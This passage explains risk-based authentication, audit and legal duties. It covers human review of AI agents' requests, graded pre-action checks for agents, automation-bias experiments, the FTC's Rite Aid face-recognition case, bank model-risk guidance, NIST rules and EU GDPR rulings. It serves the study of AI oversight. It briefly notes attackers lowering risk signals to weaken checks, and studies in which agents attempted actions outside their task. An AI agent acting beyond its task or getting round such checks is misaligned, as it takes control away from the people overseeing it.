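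Schrock defends the rule on the grounds that an attacker who suppresses a warning still faces the baseline policy. That protection is only as strong as the baseline. The rule is still useful because it makes a company decide whether its remaining checks would be enough if it had no signals at all. If a password alone wouldn't be enough, the company should require the code in the baseline and let the model add something stronger, such as a security key. Alternatively, it can keep using the model to decide who skips the code, but then it needs the evidence required for a grant, whatever it calls its baseline.

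Falling back on the baseline is sometimes the wrong response to missing information. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that systems refuse access ("fail closed") if they can't verify which organisation issued a credential or whether a tool's description is genuine. This is compatible with falling back on the baseline when a risk warning is missing, because a credential that fails verification leaves a baseline requirement unmet, while a missing warning leaves all the baseline requirements in place. If a company refused access whenever its risk ratings stopped arriving, one vendor's outage would lock out its whole staff.

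The sample advisory in Schrock's draft expires after 15 minutes. This short lifetime stops an outdated warning from locking someone out for days, but it also lets a thief who is asked for a security key wait 15 minutes and try again. To prevent this, the company's own policy can keep the demand for stronger proof in force until the user meets it or someone investigates.

### Restricting what a session can do

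Stronger authentication doesn't stop an attacker who has already got past it. In the 2022 Uber breach, an attacker with a contractor's stolen password got in through MFA fatigue. In 2023, attackers stole session tokens from Okta's support system and used them to take over sessions that customers had already authenticated. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases to argue that a system should also limit what a signed-in user can do. Its restrictions only remove permissions that the existing policy grants, so they follow a tighten-only rule.

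One of their scenarios is a doctor who signs in from an ambulance over unsecured Wi-Fi. A second factor could delay care, so the system accepts a smartcard alone. The remaining risk is

risk = L × Σ (weight × sensitivity × exposure),

where L is the likelihood of a successful attack after authentication, and the sum covers every type of record. Exposure is 0.25 if the user can only read a record, 0.50 if she can add entries, 0.75 if she can change them and 1 if she can delete it. In the ambulance, L is 0.40 and the sum is 0.815, so the risk is 0.326. Making the diagnosis read-only cuts its contribution by three quarters.

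A program then searches for the sets of permissions that lower the risk with the least loss of function. It never disables tasks that staff have marked as essential. In the ambulance, it cut the risk by 48% before disabling any task. In two other hospital scenarios, it cut the risk by 24% and 23%.

Alnour and colleagues describe this as a meaningful reduction with little loss of function. That description fits the 24% and 23% reductions better than the 48% reduction in the ambulance scenario. On their scale, where 0 means no loss and 1 means every task is disabled, the loss was 0.36 in the ambulance and about 0.09 in the other two scenarios. The reductions also depend on a very permissive starting point, in which the doctor can delete every type of record, so a hospital that never gave her those rights would gain less.

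The ambulance scenario also shows how a restriction can do harm even when every task counts as available. After the program makes the diagnosis read-only, the doctor can still adjust the care plan, but she can't correct a diagnosis she finds to be wrong. Alnour and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions can endanger patients and that their model doesn't measure this danger. They suggest pairing restrictions with an emergency override. No hospital specialists have independently assessed the results, and the risk values are expert ratings for comparing options, not calibrated probabilities.

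The researchers leave the final choice to administrators, who can approve one set of permissions in advance for each recurring situation, such as access from an ambulance. The restrictions then depend on the situation, not on a score for the individual doctor. This protects her from an odd rating on one night, but a thief in the same situation gets the same permissions she does.

### Requirements that can fall again

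A rule can also let trust grow. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) describes a check that runs before an AI agent acts and turns a risk signal into one of several ordered requirements. The agent may act alone, prepare a draft for someone to confirm, or wait until a person authorises the action. A failed verification immediately raises the requirement by one level, but only a sustained run of good results lowers it by one. Zagarella argues that this asymmetry is justified because a missed danger usually does far more harm than temporary extra checks.

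This August 2026 document is also an individual draft without IETF endorsement. It doesn't specify how to calculate the risk or how long the run of good results should be. It is also unclear when requirements rise, because under one passage they rise after a single failure, but under another they stay the same while the share of passed checks is between two thresholds.

The design can tighten requirements, but it can also remove one after good results, so it needs evidence about failures. Short runs provide very little, since an agent that fails 20% of its checks still has a 33% chance of passing five in a row. It takes about 300 passes without a failure to support a claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, and even that is weak evidence if the checks miss many failures. Zagarella also warns that an attacker who can lower the risk signal weakens the checks without triggering a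 refusal, and recommends watching for unusual drops in the requirements.

### When a person has to approve

Suppose the insurance company asks a help-desk worker to approve the claims handler's session. If his screen shows only "High risk: new device", he has no information that the model didn't have. If he calls her on the number in her personnel file, he gets independent evidence, meaning evidence that would look different if the model were wrong. He can correct the model's errors only if he has such evidence and enough time to use it.

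Even trained security analysts who have independent evidence can defer to a model. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft experiment in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 suspicious emails. Some also saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, and the researchers had deliberately made a few of these wrong.

| Wrong verdict from the agent | Analysts who made the same error with the verdict | Analysts who made it without the verdict |
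|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious" for an attack | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious" for a harmless email | 54% | 48% |

The difference for attacks is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for harmless emails could be due to chance. The analysts' deference to the agent was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which was also true in the experiment. But the result means that a person who sees "low risk" beside a request is a much weaker check on that rating than they would be if they hadn't seen it.

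Bono, who works for the company that sells the agent, concludes that analysts should review only the emails it flags as malicious. Analysts working this way found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. But when the agent wrongly labeled attacks "not malicious", analysts who saw those verdicts still caught 54% of them, and they would have missed them all if they had not reviewed those emails. A company can keep some of that protection with little extra work by giving analysts a random sample of the emails labeled "not malicious", with the verdicts hidden.

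Reviewers may not reliably undo wrong blocks. Even without the agent's verdict, analysts judged nearly half of the harmless emails malicious. The test used only five harmless emails and did not involve sign-ins, but reviewers with that error rate would leave about half of wrongly blocked users locked out.

### Evidence and time

Better evidence helped reviewers in a study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks for permission to send it. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the data came from. The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe:

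| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The gain from rearranging the facts could be due to chance, but overall, people with more evidence clearly approved fewer unsafe requests and took about twice as long. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests.

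At these rates, replacing the example service's automatic block with human approval would block fewer legitimate sign-ins but also stop fewer attacks. The model flags 90 attacks and 9,999 legitimate sign-ins a day. Reviewers with a full log would stop about 61 of the attacks and wrongly block about 1,250 legitimate sign-ins instead of all 9,999, which would take about 108 hours of work a day. With only a short description, they would need 46 hours but stop only about 40 attacks. Real reviewers might do worse because, as Axelsson warned, they may stop believing alarms that are nearly always false.

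A correct warning doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it attempted seven actions outside its task. For one group, a model passed all seven to the user, and users approved 46% of them. Another group set general rules in advance, chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since the actions included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well want.

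Frequent requests can also make people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work.

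People may also rely too little on AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) found that some participants in a simulated security centre came to accept nearly everything after a run of correct advice, while others stayed suspicious after an early error. Confident wording also made participants more likely to accept advice. The evidence from this second study is weaker because not all participants were professionals. According to the paper, everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have met an early error.

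Extra time alone may not help much. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), research on whether time pressure increases over-reliance has had mixed results, and the effect may depend on the task. Hossain and colleagues' slower reviewers also had more evidence to read, so their better decisions may be due to that evidence rather than the extra seconds. Reviewers still need some time to use the evidence, though.

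Research supports some changes to the review itself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites studies in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it, and explanations helped if checking them was easier than doing the task alone. Another option is to let the AI collect evidence and leave the verdict to a person. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security centre where an assistant gathered records from several systems and drafted reports, while analysts made the decisions.

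An organisation can also measure its reviewers as it measures its models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the insurance company plants 50 bad requests in a year and reviewers approve 12, their miss rate is 24%, with a plausible range of 14% to 37%. The same paper recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. For example, a manager with a monthly target for processed claims shouldn't decide whether the claims handler can keep working.

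## Records, independent audit and legal duties

In an audit, someone who did not build the signal checks whether it did what its builders claimed. An audit differs from validation and monitoring, which builders can carry out on their own models.

Suppose a security firm tells an insurance company that the firm's model wrongly flags 1% of legitimate sign-ins. The firm tested the model on recorded sign-ins and monitors the share it flags each day. An independent auditor would rerun the test, check which sign-ins it included, and compare the 1% with the false-positive rate among the insurer's own employees. If the firm left night-shift workers out of the test, the auditor would have less reason than the firm to overlook the omission.

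### What a decision record contains

An auditor can only reconstruct a decision that left a record. Suppose the example service blocks every sign-in its model flags. On a Tuesday morning it blocks a customer who is at home with a new phone. Two days later she proves her identity by telephone and complains. A full record of the decision would look like this:

| Item | In this case | What an auditor can't establish without it |
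|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New phone, network in Brazil | Whether the model worked from wrong data |
| Model version | 4.2 | Which model to rerun |
| Score | 0.87 | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Threshold version | 0.85, lowered from 0.90 on Monday | Whether the change caused the block |
| Policy version | 12: block if flagged | Whether the rules called for a block |
| Action | Blocked | Whether the enforcement point followed the rules |
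| Later outcome | Customer confirmed as the owner | Whether the flag was wrong |

The customer lives in Portugal, but an outdated database placed her network in Brazil. The auditor runs version 4.2 on the recorded inputs and gets 0.87, so the model worked as built. With the country corrected, the score falls to 0.41. The wrong country explains the high score, but a score of 0.87 would not have led to a block on Sunday, before the service lowered the threshold. The service needs to fix both the database and the decision to lower the threshold.

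The record must contain the inputs as the model received them. If the auditor had to look up the customer's country again after someone had corrected it in the database, the model would return 0.41 instead of the recorded 0.87, and the auditor might blame a software fault for the difference. If the record omitted the outcome, the service might count the block as having stopped a thief.

Signals from other organisations and from language models need more detailed records. The CAEP risk event has no field for a model version, so the insurer would have to get the version from the security firm. For a language model, the record should include the prompt, the full text of the case and the verdict, because a rerun may give a different answer.

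Some services store a hash of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. It lets an auditor confirm that inputs someone produces later are the original ones, but nobody can rebuild lost inputs from it. Hashes also make it hard to alter a log unnoticed. Each entry's hash can cover both the new record and the previous hash:

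hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. Changing an old record then changes every later hash. If the service gives the latest hash to an outsider each day, it can't quietly rewrite its history, although it could still have written a false record in the first place.

### Logging and privacy

Logs that can be used to settle complaints also show where people were and when. The example service would collect 365 million such records a year. Anyone who stole them would learn users' cities and usual browsers. In the student study by Wiefling and colleagues, simulated attackers who knew these details were the hardest to detect.

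The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives organisations reasons both to limit records and to keep them. Under Article 5, which appears in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs, for no longer than it needs them. It must also keep the data accurate and be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is difficult without records.

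The service can reduce this conflict by keeping some records longer than others. It could keep the full inputs for its 10,089 daily flags and a random 1% of other sign-ins, which is about 20,000 records a day instead of a million. It could keep the remaining inputs for a few months, until most victims have had time to report a takeover, and then delete them. If it deleted them immediately, it would have the inputs for only about one in 100 of the attacks it missed.

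Hashing protects privacy less than it seems to. The most common type of network address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes to find the one that matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

### The Rite Aid case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had neither the tests nor the records needed for an audit. According to an FTC press release, the company used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters and other wrongdoers. The FTC filed its complaint in December 2023 (FTC, 2023), and Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for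 five years*, the company said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot before the investigation.

The company compared camera images of shoppers with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the watchlist pictures were blurred or badly lit. If the matching score exceeded a threshold, employees got a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction, which for most people on the list was to approach them and ask them to leave. The alert generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

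According to the complaint, Rite Aid didn't ask either of its two suppliers for accuracy tests and didn't measure false matches during its pilot. The first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification.

There were thousands of false matches. One picture caused over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores across the country. Another, taken in the Bronx, caused over 1,000 alerts between May and July 2020, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman, although they described the picture she had supposedly matched as "a white lady with blonde hair".

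An auditor could have found this problem by sorting the alerts by picture, place and time, without seeing the suppliers' software. Over 2,000 alerts came so soon before or after an alert for the same person in a distant city that nobody could have travelled between the two places in time.

However, the records were too incomplete to give an error rate. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. For example, a store might have 900 alerts and record outcomes for 300, including 100 false matches. The share of false alerts could then be anywhere from 11%, if all the other alerts were right, to 78%, if they were all wrong.

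The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 5 March 2024, bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores and online shops for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any models derived from them. If it uses another biometric system on customers, or returns to face recognition after the ban, it must meet conditions that closely match the alleged failures:

| Alleged failure | Requirement |
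|---|---|
| No accuracy tests | Tests before use and every year, in conditions like those of real use, with error rates by group |
| No test results sought from suppliers | Contracts that oblige suppliers to provide the information needed to assess risks |
| Most outcomes unrecorded | A record, for each output, of any finding that it was wrong and of what employees did |
| Bad pictures left on the watchlist | A monthly review that removes pictures linked to two or more wrong outputs |
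| Little or no training about false matches | Yearly training that covers the system's limits and people's tendency to trust machines |

The tests must also examine how far outside evidence, such as an identity document, can verify the system's outputs. A second face recognition system wouldn't count as outside evidence, so the check avoids errors that both systems might share. Rite Aid must notify people when it takes a potentially harmful action against them, unless safety concerns prevent this. It has seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to answer it.

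The order forbids Rite Aid from using any system without sound scientific evidence that its outputs are "likely to be accurate", but it sets no maximum error rate. If "likely to be accurate" means that most alerts must be right, a model with the example service's precision of 0.9% would fail, even though it may be good enough to trigger a phone code.

The order treats typing patterns as biometric information and covers systems that control access to information or networks. The rules would therefore cover an online shop that checked how its customers type, but not a score based only on accounts and devices. Employee authentication is exempt if the employees have consented.

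The FTC's order requires outside assessors to review Rite Aid's information security, but not the accuracy of its matches. The company may test accuracy itself, so an audit of those tests depends on the FTC using its power to demand the records. The order binds only Rite Aid, although The Record quotes FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya calling it a "baseline" for the industry.

### How banks check their models

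US banks have had official guidance on checking models since 2011, when regulators issued SR 11-7. Three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance divides validation into three parts.

Conceptual soundness means that a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. A reviewer of a sign-in model might ask whether a new device should count as a warning sign at a company that replaces laptops every few months. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and data change.

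Outcomes analysis is easier for loans than for sign-ins, because a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while a service may never learn that an attacker signed in.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. A junior analyst who reports to the head of the team that built the model may have only the expertise. The regulators consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation. This is reasonable, but outsiders can check reporting lines much more easily than they can judge rigour.

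A bank's internal auditors have a narrower job than the auditor described above. They evaluate whether the bank's validation and other checks are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but they generally don't repeat the validation.

The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents. A bank's isolation forest for scoring logins probably falls within its definition of a model, but a language model that triages the resulting alerts does not. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced that the OCC and the other two agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

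### When the vendor keeps the model secret

Banks often buy models whose code and data they can't see. The Federal Reserve accepts this but still expects a bank to understand a bought model's design, development data and performance, and to check its results in use. The insurance company is in the same position with the security firm, and it can find out some things without the firm's help:

| What the insurer wants to know | Can it find out alone? |
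|---|---|
| How many legitimate employees the model flags | Yes, with a silent trial |
| Which details affect a rating | Partly, by submitting pairs of test cases that differ in one detail |
| Whether the firm has changed the model | Sometimes, by resubmitting the same test cases every week |
| How many attacks the model misses | Only very roughly |
| Whether the firm tested the model on its own training data | No |

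If a silent trial flags 100 of 10,000 legitimate sign-ins, the false-positive rate is 1%, with a plausible range of 0.8% to 1.2%. Even if the model flagged all 12 takeovers the insurer suffered in a year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. Tests with made-up cases work only if the firm accepts them. A changed rating in those tests may also reflect new data about a network address instead of a new model.

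For everything else, the insurer depends on its contract with the firm. The contract can require test results with the number of cases they are based on, a description of the training data, a version number with every rating, and notice before the firm changes the model or its thresholds. If the firm won't show the insurer its model, the two can appoint an expert to examine it in confidence and report only the findings.

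Vendors have a legitimate reason not to publish the features a model uses or the kinds of attack it often misses, because attackers could use these details to avoid detection. This is a weak reason to withhold the false-positive rate from customers, since knowing it helps an attacker very little.

### NIST's requirements for identity systems

The final version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in July 2025, contains a list of requirements much like the contract terms above. It covers all uses of AI and machine learning in identity systems:

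- Organisations must document these uses and tell those who rely on them. Services that make access decisions with information from an identity provider must know if it used AI to produce that information.
- Organisations must tell anyone who uses their technology how they trained their models, what data they used, how often they update the models, and the results of all the testing they completed.
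- Organisations that use AI, or rely on services that do, must assess the privacy risks and document the assessment.
- They should also apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for evaluating the risks of AI. This is a recommendation, while the other three are mandatory for those whom the guidelines bind.

Of the duties on the list, sharing test results is the most useful to a receiver. But the list itself doesn't require any particular test or set a maximum error rate, so a vendor that had run no tests would have no results to share.

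NIST gives risk scoring as an example of a supplemental control, one added to the baseline. An organisation that adds such a control must document it and assess how well it counters threats and how it affects privacy and users' experience.

Organisations must also evaluate their identity systems continuously. NIST recommends measures including failed authentications, confirmed and suspected fraud, help-desk calls, and the number of redress requests and the time taken to resolve them. It also advises comparing results across groups of users, if possible with data the organisation already has, such as postcodes.

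None of these measures is a false-positive rate for a risk score. If the example service blocked everyone it flagged, it could report ten confirmed takeovers in a million sign-ins, a fraud rate of 0.001%, while locking out 9,999 legitimate users a day. The only signs of the problem would be the calls and complaints.

The rules on redress, which cover correcting harm after a mistake, would help those users more directly. Both the service and its identity provider must have a complaints process that is easy to find on a public website and lets people track their case. Staff must review the evidence impartially, collect more if necessary and resolve the case quickly. A person must be available to override any algorithm that helps to handle complaints. Both organisations must also protect the process from fraud, since a thief can pose as a locked-out customer.

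Evaluations of the system must include findings from complaints. These findings can supply the "later outcome" missing from many decision records, but only for people who complain.

The guidelines bind US federal agencies, except for national security systems. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the web version of one chapter, states that agencies must carry out the risk process for all their online services, and advises them to require documentation from identity providers that want to work with them. The guidelines are voluntary for private companies and for state, local and tribal governments. NIST doesn't explicitly address programs that authenticate to each other or use software interfaces on a person's behalf, so much of what AI agents do is outside the scope.

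### When a score is itself the decision

In the EU, a company that only supplies a score can be responsible for an automated decision. The case before the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) began when a German woman, named only as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

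Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

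The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Similarly, when the security firm sends the insurer HIGH with no reasons, the insurer can't explain the result.

Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person needs safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have someone at the company intervene, to give her view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must also require appropriate statistical methods and steps to minimise errors, which in practice means measuring the errors.

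The judgment concerned credit, and it is unclear whether it applies to sign-ins. A request for a phone code hardly affects anyone significantly, but losing access to a bank account or a job for weeks might. How the insurer uses the rating also matters. If it locks out everyone rated HIGH, it draws strongly on the rating, and a help-desk worker who approves nearly every lockout may not change that. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day the ruling came out, the city's data protection authority discussed what it means for AI systems that prepare decisions.

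A company can rely on security to be exempt from Article 22 of the GDPR only if a law authorises the automated decisions and provides safeguards; it isn't enough to declare that its model serves security. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, mentions ensuring "the security and reliability of a service" as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its testing and record-keeping duties on uses listed as high-risk, with some exceptions for security. Login risk scores aren't on the list, and the entry on biometric identification leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A recital also excludes biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity. But the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, so a model that watches signed-in staff could be high-risk if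 their employer also uses it to judge their work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR and postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, so companies need to check which version of each law is in force.

A later case determined how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* adds that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how.

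A company can't refuse to provide information simply by claiming a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the company must disclose the supposed secret to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses the claim. This is similar to a buyer and a vendor appointing a confidential expert, except that the vendor can't decline.

If the blocked customer in Portugal were entitled to such an explanation, she could learn that the model had placed her network in Brazil and prove it wrong. She still wouldn't learn how often the model makes such mistakes, because the explanation would cover only the decision about her.
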